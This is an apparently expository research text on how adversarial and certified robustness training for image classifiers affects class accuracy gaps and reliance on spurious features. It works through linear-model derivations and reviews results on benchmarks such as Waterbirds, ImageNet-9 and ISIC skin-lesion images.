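The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest classes doubles from 26 to 52 percentage points as the noise rises from 0.12 to 1.00. At higher noise levels the gap narrows, but only because accuracy on the strongest class also falls and accuracy on the weakest is already so low that it can't fall much further. Cats were the weakest class at both 0.12 and 1.00.

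Smoothing produces even larger gaps if the network has not seen noise in training. Without smoothing, class accuracies in one such network ranged from 78% to 96%. With smoothing at a noise level of 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had an accuracy of zero. Training on noisy images prevents most of this collapse. Averaging over 10 noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the weakest class's accuracy at $\sigma=0.5$ from 46% to 51%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero.

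Adversarial training, which gives no certificates, has a similar effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that it raised the clean error on cats from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on ships only from 3.5% to 6.4%. They report the same pattern for randomized smoothing. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that ordinary networks already have accuracy gaps between classes and that adversarial training usually widens them, so the robustness method is not their only cause.

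Xu and colleagues explain the widening with a model of two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. A perturbation can move examples of both classes toward the boundary, so the best robust linear classifier is the one that would be best if the centres were closer together. Its boundary lies further into the spread-out class. Clean error rises for that class, which was already the harder one, and falls for the compact class, even though both are equally common. Minority groups are also usually hard for networks trained with ERM.

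The problem also occurs in more recent models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a certified robustness score for each class in 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, and cats had the lowest score in 76% of them. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This correlation may be partly arithmetic, since a model whose scores are all close to zero cannot have a large gap.

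## How a constraint on all input changes can increase reliance on spurious features

When the radius is small enough that the balls around differently labelled examples don't overlap, a classifier can be robust and still correct on every group. But requiring robustness to every input change within that radius can still change which features the classifier relies on. If a spurious feature is hard to perturb, using it makes the classifier more robust, so the constraint can increase the weight on that feature even when ordinary training would ignore it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) works out this effect for linear models and then looks for it in image networks.

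### The penalty in a linear model

Their model predicts a number instead of a class. The target is $Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$, where $X$ is a vector of Gaussian features with covariance $\Sigma$, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. Each feature is either core or spurious, and $\theta^*$ is zero on the spurious features. These are correlated with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore recovers $\theta^*$ and gives the spurious features no weight. Any weight they receive in adversarial training must come from the robustness constraint.

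The adversarial loss is the expected squared error after the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in some norm $\ell_p$:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\left(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\right)^2\right].$$

Let $e=Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$ be the error without an attack. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the error by $|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle|$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ by Hölder's inequality. Here $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$, with $1/p+1/q=1$. Some perturbation reaches this limit, and either it or its negative moves the error away from zero, so the worst squared error is $(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$.

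The error $e$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$, and its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_\theta$. Expanding the square and taking the expectation gives

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise the dual norm of the weights. The error variance is flat near $\theta^*$, so a small step that shrinks $\|\theta\|_q$ hardly raises the variance but lowers the penalty in proportion to the step's length. The optimum therefore moves away from $\theta^*$, and the formula does not prevent it from moving toward the spurious features.

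The argument also applies to classification. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove a matching result for linear classifiers with labels $y=\pm1$. If the loss is convex and does not increase with the margin $y\langle x,\theta\rangle$, the worst attack reduces the margin to $y\langle x,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$.

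### A feature and its copy

Suppose the target equals the core feature $x_1$, and the spurious feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in training. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the core feature, while the weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ use both features equally. Both predict every training example perfectly, so their training objectives can differ only in the penalty.

| Attack | What the attack limits | Dual norm of the weights | Core only | Equal split |
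|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of the changes | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Straight-line distance | Length of the weight vector | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single change | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

With an $\ell_1$ budget of $\varepsilon$, an attacker can change the core-only output by $\varepsilon$ but the split output by only $\varepsilon/2$, because each feature has half the weight. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change the split output by at most $0.71\varepsilon$, by changing both features by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full $\varepsilon$, so splitting the weight gives no protection.

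If the copy reverses its sign at test time, so that $x_2=-x_1$, the core-only model still predicts correctly, but the split model outputs $\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_1=0$ for every input. With three copies instead of one, four equal weights of $\tfrac14$ have an $\ell_2$ norm of only 0.5, so they incur an even smaller penalty. When the copies reverse, the output is $\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac34x_1=-\tfrac12x_1$, which has the wrong sign.

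A photograph's background is like the case with three copies because it often fills more pixels than the object. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, a cue spread over many pixels is harder to remove than an equally strong cue confined to a few.

### When the copy is imperfect

In practice the spurious feature only correlates with the core one. Suppose both features have variance 1, their correlation is $\rho=0.9$, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. Setting the gradient of the $\ell_2$ adversarial loss to zero gives

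$$\theta=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^*,$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and increases with $\varepsilon$ in this example. This is also the solution of ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the ordinary loss. The table gives the weights and the outputs for an input where the features agree, $(1,1)$, and one where they disagree, $(1,-1)$. The correct output is 1 for both.

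| $\varepsilon$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Output at $(1,1)$ | Output at $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The penalty shrinks the core weight, which leaves an error that the spurious feature can partly predict. A small spurious weight $b$ reduces this error in proportion to $b$ but adds only about $b^2$ to the squared norm. The spurious feature therefore gets some weight at any positive $\varepsilon$ until the penalty sets all weights to zero, which happens here at $\varepsilon \approx 1.68$ by a formula from Ribeiro and colleagues.

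At $(1,-1)$ the output stays positive, so a classifier that used its sign would still be correct, though with little margin. But if the spurious feature is twice as large, at $(1,-2)$, the output turns negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.57.

Moayeri and colleagues ran similar calculations with two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance by the spurious features' share of the squared weights. This share rose with $\varepsilon$ under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. For large $\ell_1$ budgets it levelled off at 60%, the fraction of features that were spurious, because an $\ell_1$ attack penalizes the largest weight and so pushes all weights toward the same size. They then disturbed the correlations at test time and compared each model with one restricted to the core features. The unrestricted model was consistently more vulnerable, even when its loss had been lower before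 the disturbance.

### Feature scale under $\ell_\infty$ attacks

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, moving weight from one feature to the other leaves the penalty unchanged. What matters is which feature reduces the remaining error more per unit of weight. In the two-feature example, let the spurious feature have standard deviation $s$ instead of 1. After the penalty has shrunk the core weight, the predictable part of the error is proportional to the core feature. The core feature's covariance with itself is 1, while the spurious feature's covariance with it is $s\rho$. The spurious feature therefore gets weight only if

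$$s\rho>1.$$

This never happens when the two features have the same scale, because $\rho$ is below 1. With $\rho=0.9$, it happens only if the spurious feature varies at least 1.11 times as much as the core feature.

Once the condition holds, the $\ell_\infty$ penalty can be more harmful than the $\ell_2$ penalty. With $s=2$, the optimal model uses only the spurious feature from $\varepsilon\approx0.77$ until all weights become zero at $\varepsilon\approx2.24$. In this range, its output has the wrong sign on inputs where the features disagree.

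Moayeri and colleagues found the same dependence in their five-feature model. When all features had equal scale, the $\ell_\infty$ solution did not rely on the spurious ones, but multiplying the spurious features by a larger factor increased its reliance on them. This happens because the attacker can change every feature by the same $\varepsilon$, so a feature with a wide range loses a smaller share of its signal. In a photograph, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 could erase a faint marking on a bird's wing but not the difference between forest and water.

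The Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights, is well known for dropping features by setting many weights to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training gave weights almost identical to those of the Lasso. Deep networks seem to behave similarly. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) builds on earlier findings that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training makes networks rely much more on some input features than on others, and that this makes them less reliable.

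Whether a feature survives adversarial training depends on how easily an attack can disturb it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies small artificial networks in which the robust and non-robust features are known in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones, even in settings where ordinary training kept every feature. An image classifier could lose a faint wing marking that determines the label in this way, while keeping a spurious background that is robust.

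### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image networks behave like the linear model. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each architecture, they used five $\ell_2$ budgets, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets, from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared these twenty networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures on five benchmarks.

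| Benchmark | Measure | $\ell_2$ networks | $\ell_\infty$ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Accuracy gap between majority and minority groups | Larger than ordinary in 10 of 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Accuracy lost when the background comes from a random class | Larger in 9 of 10 | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | Accuracy on household photographs, relative to ImageNet accuracy | Lower | Lower |
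| RIVAL10 | Sensitivity to the foreground relative to the background | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Sensitivity to core regions relative to other regions | Lower | Not lower |

Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final linear layer on the Waterbirds training set. All ten $\ell_2$ networks had a wider gap between majority and minority accuracy than the ordinary network, and the gap grew almost steadily with the budget. Six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks also had a wider gap, which is little more than one would expect by chance.

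The $\ell_2$ result is good evidence of greater reliance on backgrounds but only indirect evidence about worst-group accuracy. The measure pools landbirds on water with waterbirds on land, so it may hide a difference between the two. A gap can also widen because majority accuracy rises. Because the earlier layers were frozen, the experiment tests features learned under attack on ImageNet, which has no Waterbirds groups. Adversarial training on Waterbirds, where 240 minority images would contribute to the loss, could give a different result.

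The effect may be partly due to robust training removing useful detail from the features. The ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 classified 56.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. If its features describe birds less well, a new final layer is likely to rely more on the background. The robustness constraint would still be the cause, but it would act through a loss of information about the bird, a mechanism the linear model does not include.

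Testing on ImageNet-9 doesn't require training a new layer. The dataset groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes objects onto new backgrounds from the same class or a random class. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9% for the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks did. Moayeri and colleagues compared this with results on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole image and so preserves the link between object and background. All networks lost about the same share of their accuracy on ImageNet-C. This pattern fits greater reliance on spurious features in adversarially trained networks,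 but ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

The last two benchmarks add noise to one region of an image at a time. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, built Salient ImageNet-1M by having people judge which visual features belong to the object and which merely appear alongside it. They define core accuracy $a_C$ as accuracy with noise outside the core region, and spurious accuracy $a_S$ as accuracy with noise inside it. Relative core sensitivity is then

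$$\text{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}.$$

The denominator of RCS is the largest gap possible for a network with the same average accuracy, so a network's general tolerance of noise doesn't distort the comparison. In a study of 42 pretrained networks, adversarial training lowered the RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

For the twenty networks, sensitivity to the object fell on both benchmarks as the $\ell_2$ budget rose. For the $\ell_\infty$ networks, however, relative sensitivity fell on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that feature scale explains the difference. Ten broad classes tend to have very different backgrounds, whereas with 1,000 classes a small change to a background may be enough to make it fit a wrong class. The spurious features would then have a smaller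 scale, and the linear model predicts that $\ell_\infty$ training would ignore them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not measure the scales.

Conversely, they also tested whether a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by raising one colour channel by 0.25, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same colour pattern. Networks trained with a stronger colour correlation were more accurate under attack, and the advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. Using a spurious feature can therefore improve a network's robustness score when the test data preserves the correlation.

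Results on other architectures mostly agreed. A wider ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 had a 50% larger accuracy drop on ImageNet-9 than its ordinary counterpart. However, some $\ell_\infty$ networks seemed to rely less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The linear model cannot explain this because its ordinary solution already gives spurious features no weight. Explaining it requires a model whose ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature.

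### When perturbations reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse such a model. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core attribute always equals the label, and the spurious attribute equals it with probability $\zeta$, so $\zeta=0.95$ corresponds to the 95% in Waterbirds. Each attribute produces a Gaussian feature with mean $+\mu_n$ or $-\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. They define the separability of a feature as

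$$m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n,$$

which is larger when the feature's two clusters are further apart relative to their spread. A higher $m_1$ makes the core attribute easier to read, and a higher $m_2$ does the same for the spurious one.

In adversarial training, the attack changes whenever the classifier changes, which makes exact analysis difficult, so Wang and colleagues use a two-stage procedure instead. They find the best linear classifier for the clean data, use it once to perturb every training example toward the wrong side of its decision boundary, and then find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data. To compare the two norms fairly, they multiply the $\ell_2$ budget by the square root of the number of dimensions.

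They found that both kinds of perturbation, with a budget of 0.01, can lower accuracy on balanced test data when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. This agrees with Moayeri and colleagues. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and could also raise it under a strong correlation if the core feature was more separable.

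A simplified version of the model shows why. Let each feature be a single number with noise variance 1, and let the classifier be a least-squares fit, which weights each feature by its average shift between labels divided by its variance within a label. The core feature's average shift is $\mu_1$. The spurious feature's is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because the minority examples partly cancel the majority. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both and leaves the variances unchanged, so the feature with the smaller average shift loses the larger share of its weight. Reliance on the spurious feature falls exactly when

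$$(2\zeta-1)\mu_2<\mu_1.$$

An $\ell_2$ perturbation instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight. The minority examples spread out the spurious feature, so its weight is low relative to its average shift, and the perturbation removes a smaller share of it than of the core feature. In this simplified version, an $\ell_2$ perturbation therefore increases relative reliance on the spurious feature for any $\zeta$ between 0.5 and 1. The table gives the accuracy on clean minority examples after the two-stage procedure.

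| $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (spurious) | $\zeta$ | No perturbation | $\ell_\infty$, budget 0.2 | $\ell_2$, budget 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 73.3% | 74.1% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 93.4% |

In the first row, the spurious feature's average shift is 1.8, larger than the core feature's shift of 1, and both perturbations reduce minority accuracy. In the second row, the average shift is only 0.8, so the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation raises minority accuracy. It also does so in the third row, despite the severe correlation, because the core feature is strong enough. The gains are less than one percentage point, and the largest is in a row where minority accuracy was already high. For a dataset skewed as strongly as Waterbirds, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations would reduce minority accuracy if the background's average contrast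 were more than about 1.1 times the bird's.

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions with a linear classifier on artificial two-dimensional data. The results matched the theory both for the two-stage procedure and for standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step. This suggests that the two-stage simplification does not create the effect. They did not test deep networks or photographs because they had no good way to measure or adjust how separable a feature is in real data. Their results therefore don't show which regime Waterbirds is in, and a network that learns its own features may change their separability during training.

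Their measure is also the average accuracy over groups, not worst-group accuracy. This makes little difference in the two-dimensional model, because the two minority groups have the same accuracy. Lowering the relative weight on the spurious feature raises both that accuracy and the average. In real data, the average over groups can rise while worst-group accuracy falls.

### From adversarial to certified training

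None of the twenty networks came with certificates, so the benchmark results do not directly show what certified training does. For linear classifiers, however, the argument about dual norms carries over exactly. The attacked margin $y\langle x,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ stays positive up to a radius of

$$r(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\theta\rangle|}{\|\theta\|_q},$$

and this is a certificate. For the training input $(1,1)$ in the example with an exact copy, the core-only classifier has a radius of 1 in every norm. The split classifier has a radius of 2 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 1.41 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Training for a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 1.2 would reject the core-only classifier and accept the split one, even though the split one cannot classify $(1,-1)$.

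The same pressure applies to nonlinear networks with an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of 1. The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are 2.83 apart, but their core coordinates differ by only 2. A score that depends only on the core coordinate can differ by at most 2 between these inputs, while a score that uses both coordinates can differ by 2.83. If the loss keeps falling as margins grow beyond 1, the network can lower it further by also using the spurious feature.

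Randomized smoothing leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged, and the radius formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reduces to $|\langle x,\theta\rangle|/\|\theta\|_2$ at any noise level. The effect on minority groups comes from training on noisy inputs. With a squared loss, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ adds exactly $\sigma^2\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the expected loss, which is the ridge penalty from the example with correlation 0.9. This penalty shifts weight toward the spurious feature even though training involves no attack. At $\sigma=0.5$, the trained model outputs 0.88 when the features agree and 0.29 when they disagree.

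For a single linear layer, the IBP bound on $\ell_\infty$ attacks is exact, so the penalty is the sum of absolute weights and the condition on feature scale applies. The effect is harder to predict in deeper networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) finds that training with IBP makes the bounds tighter, which favours weights with little cancellation between paths. A single layer can compute a background's average colour with weights of one sign, whereas recognising a beak probably takes several layers of comparisons between neighbouring pixels. IBP training might therefore penalise core features more than the exact worst-case loss would, but this is a conjecture.

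In the linear examples where the spurious feature gets any weight, a larger radius increases that weight relative to the other feature's. Loose bounds enlarge the effective radius, so certified training could increase reliance on the spurious feature more than adversarial training does at the same nominal radius. At a large enough radius, though, the penalty reduces all the weights to zero and the model ignores both features.

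All of these penalties apply to the core weights because a uniform constraint allows changes to the core feature. If only the spurious feature can change, the same derivation gives a penalty on only the spurious weight.

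## Certified training against changes to the spurious feature alone

A masked constraint removes the penalty on the core weights. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and mask $m$, the worst change of up to $\kappa$ per feature reduces the margin to

$$y\langle x,\theta\rangle-\kappa\|m\odot\theta\|_1.$$

In the earlier example with a core feature and its exact copy, the core-only weights now incur no penalty, while the equal split loses $\kappa/2$. The conflict between the radius and the minority groups also disappears. In the four-point example, the core rule's prediction stays the same however far the spurious coordinate moves, so its masked certificate is unlimited on all four groups. The spurious rule's masked certificate is 3, the distance at which the spurious coordinate changes sign.

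### From a mask to a training loss

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, apply this idea to deep networks. Each training example $x_n$ with label $y_n$ comes with a mask $m_n$ that marks its irrelevant features, and training minimises

$$\sum_n\left\{\ell\left(f(x_n),y_n\right)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\left(f(x_n+\delta\odot m_n),y_n\right)\right\}.$$

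The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the worst loss that changing the masked features by at most $\kappa$ can cause. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\kappa=1$ lets every masked pixel take any value.

The maximum is too expensive to compute exactly, so Heo and colleagues test three substitutes. Avg-Ex averages the loss over random noise in the masked region, PGD-Ex uses the perturbation found by an attack, and IBP-Ex uses interval bounds. IBP-Ex computes its loss in four steps:

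1. Replace the input by the interval $[x-\kappa m,\ x+\kappa m]$, which has zero width for every feature outside the mask.
2. Propagate the interval through the network to get a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each class's score.
3. Build a worst-case score vector $\tilde f$ from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all other classes.
4. Add the two losses, $\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\ell(\tilde f,y)$.

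The small network from the earlier IBP example, with input $x_1=1.0$ and $x_2=0.5$, shows the effect of the mask. Suppose $h_1$ is the score for class A, $2h_2$ is the score for class B, A is the correct class, and only $x_2$ is irrelevant. With $\kappa=0.1$, $x_1$ stays at 1.0 and $x_2$ ranges over $[0.4, 0.6]$. Then $h_1\in[1.4, 1.6]$ and $h_2\in[0, 0.2]$, so the worst-case scores are 1.4 for A and 0.4 for B. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 on these scores and 0.20 on the clean scores of 1.5 and 0, for a total of 0.51 if $\alpha=1$.

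The guaranteed lead of class A is 1.0, compared with 0.6 when both features can change by 0.1. IBP can certify this input for changes of up to 0.3 to $x_2$ alone, but only up to 0.167 when both features can change. The mask also tightens the bounds because fewer intervals enter the calculation.

Heo and colleagues start training at $\kappa=0$ and raise $\kappa$ gradually, as is standard for IBP, usually to the largest value at which training still converges.

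### Why a flat slope at the training points is not enough

An older way to use masks is to penalise the network's gradient, the slope of its output with respect to each input feature. The method that Heo and colleagues call Grad-Reg adds

$$\lambda\sum_n\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n)\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

to the ordinary loss. The $\lambda$ term pushes the slope along the masked features toward zero at each training point. The $\beta$ term is weight decay, which keeps all of the network's parameters small and so makes its output smoother.

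Without enough smoothing, a network can satisfy the gradient penalty and still rely entirely on the spurious feature. In the four-point example, the spurious coordinate $x_2$ is always $+3$ or $-3$. The score $\sin(\pi x_2/6)$ equals 1 at $x_2=3$ and $-1$ at $x_2=-3$, so it gives the same predictions as the spurious rule. Its slope is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero too.

Excluding such functions requires limiting how quickly the slope can change between training points. Weight decay does this, but it smooths the network in every direction, including along the core features.

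An interval bound covers a range of input values instead of the slope at one point. At $\kappa=1$ it would barely reveal the problem, because the score at $x_2=3$ can only fall from 1 to 0.87. Once $\kappa$ exceeds 3, the interval includes points where the score has the wrong sign, and the bound must account for them. IBP-Ex therefore needs a large enough $\kappa$ but no extra smoothing, and the mask allows a large $\kappa$ without constraining the core feature.

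Heo and colleagues analyse the difference with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose smoothness depends on a length scale. Let $s$ be the expected inverse square of the length scale, so a small $s$ means very smooth functions. Even if the slope along the spurious feature is zero at every training point, shifting that feature by $\delta$ changes the output by an amount that grows with $s\delta$, so the change stays small only if $s$ is small.

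For robust training, they show that the change is at most

$$2\,C\,s\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest distance, along the spurious feature, from any possible input to an input where training has made the loss small. The constant $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest such distance to a training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. More thorough robust training reduces $C$, so the bound can shrink while $s$ stays the same.

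The proof for the gradient penalty relies on approximations, and neither result is about neural networks, although Heo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a three-layer network trained on two-dimensional data. Without weight decay, Grad-Reg produced a boundary that did not vary with the irrelevant coordinate near the training points but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened this boundary, whereas IBP-Ex produced an almost straight one without any weight decay.

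### Results on leaves, skin lesions and digits

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets with known spurious features:

- **Plant** contains images of leaves, labelled healthy or diseased. Ordinary networks partly rely on the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the mask covers the background. The test images have the background replaced by an average colour.
- **ISIC** contains photographs of skin lesions, 2,282 cancerous and 19,372 benign. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the cancerous ones do. The mask covers the patch.
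- **Decoy-MNIST** joins each handwritten digit to a decoy of equal size whose colour reveals the label. The mask covers the decoy. In the test images, the decoy matches a randomly chosen wrong label.

The meaning of "group" varies by dataset. The groups in Plant and Decoy-MNIST are the labels, two in Plant and ten in Decoy-MNIST, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any label after the cue has gone or become misleading. In the usual sense of "group", every test image in Decoy-MNIST belongs to a minority group that has no training images. Only ISIC defines its groups by label and spurious feature, as Waterbirds does. It has three groups instead of four because no cancerous images have a patch.

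The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Plant | ISIC | Decoy-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.8% | 55.9% | 10.5% |
| Group DRO | 58.0% | 58.5% | 28.1% |
| Grad-Reg | 68.2% | 60.2% | 46.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 78.5% | 64.4% | 51.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 73.8% | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| IBP-Ex with Grad-Reg | 80.1% | 65.2% | 95.0% |
| PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg | 76.7% | 67.5% | 95.8% |

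IBP-Ex did better than ERM and group DRO on all three datasets. On Plant, it beat ERM by 19 percentage points, far more than the variation between runs. These results are strong evidence that certified training can raise worst-group accuracy when the constraint covers only the spurious feature.

The comparison with group DRO is less informative. Heo and colleagues call it unfair because a mask for each image contains more information than a group label. Group DRO also had no minority examples to learn from on Decoy-MNIST. Its reported accuracies on that dataset may be a copying error, because an appendix lists the same two accuracies and standard deviations for Grad-Reg at one setting.

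PGD-Ex gives no guarantee, but it was about as accurate as IBP-Ex on ISIC and more accurate on the other two datasets. Most of the gain over ERM therefore seems to come from the mask rather than the guaranteed bounds. IBP-Ex is faster, taking 2.2 times as long as ERM on ISIC, while PGD-Ex takes 4.9 times as long. But the bounds in IBP-Ex become too loose in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers.

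They did not run IBP-Ex on their fourth dataset, a six-class subset of Salient ImageNet. With a ResNet-18 on this dataset, PGD-Ex raised relative core sensitivity from 0.48 to 0.59 and lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%. Adding Grad-Reg to PGD-Ex raised relative core sensitivity to 0.65, with 94.6% accuracy.

Heo and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for any of these datasets. Training on a guaranteed bound does not ensure that the bound will certify a new image, so it is unknown how many test predictions had a masked certificate, or at what $\kappa$.

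In one experiment on benign ISIC images with a patch, painting over the patch in a skin-like colour reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP-Ex and from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex, though both results varied by about 17 points between runs. An image whose prediction changed cannot have had a certificate that covered the repainting, so for IBP-Ex at least 17% of these images must have lacked one.

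### The loss of accuracy on cancer

On ISIC, the gain for one group came with a loss for another.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% |
| IBP-Ex with Grad-Reg | 66.6% | 99.6% | 68.9% |
| PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

IBP-Ex raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by 12.5 points and lowered accuracy on cancer by 11.9 points. The lowest group average in a row can be higher than the worst-group accuracy reported above because the worst group differs between runs. With IBP-Ex, for example, the lower of the two group averages is 67.7%, but the average of each run's worst-group accuracy is 64.2%.

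The two changes are almost equal, which suggests that the network mainly became less likely to predict cancer. ERM labels 79.6% of cancerous lesions as cancer, but also 44.1% of benign lesions without a patch, a difference of 35.5 points. For IBP-Ex, the rates are 67.7% and 31.6%, a difference of 36.1 points. By this measure, IBP-Ex is hardly better than ERM at distinguishing cancerous from benign lesions when there is no patch. PGD-Ex with Grad-Reg does somewhat better, with a difference of 40.0 points.

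Such a shift would happen because the patch is evidence about the diagnosis. Cancers make up about 11% of all images but 19% of those without a patch, so a network that uses the patch can learn to predict cancer more often when there isn't one. A network that ignores the patch can't use this evidence, so some of the drop in accuracy on cancers could remain even if it ignored the patch perfectly.

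Worst-group accuracy rises in this case because the worst group consisted of benign cases. But the share of missed cancers grows from about 20% to 32%, and a clinic might well consider the additional missed cancers worse than the false alarms avoided. The size of the increase is uncertain, since accuracy on cancer varied between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for ERM and 4.8 for IBP-Ex.

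### When many irrelevant features carry the label

In Decoy-MNIST, half of each image is irrelevant to the digit, but every pixel in that half indicates the label. Neither IBP-Ex nor Grad-Reg alone exceeded 50% accuracy on the worst digit, but the two combined reached 95%.

Heo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a regression problem that has $D$ irrelevant features, each equal to the target $y$, and one core feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds independent noise to the irrelevant features. If that noise has variance 1, the best linear model gives each irrelevant feature a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature $K/(D+K)$.

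This happens because independent noise averages out. The mean of $D$ noisy copies has variance $1/D$, so it becomes a better predictor than the core feature once $D$ exceeds $K$. The table shows the result for $K=10$. The last column gives the output when the target and the core feature are both 1 but all the irrelevant features have switched to $-1$.

| Irrelevant features | Core weight | Total irrelevant weight | Output after the switch |
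|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

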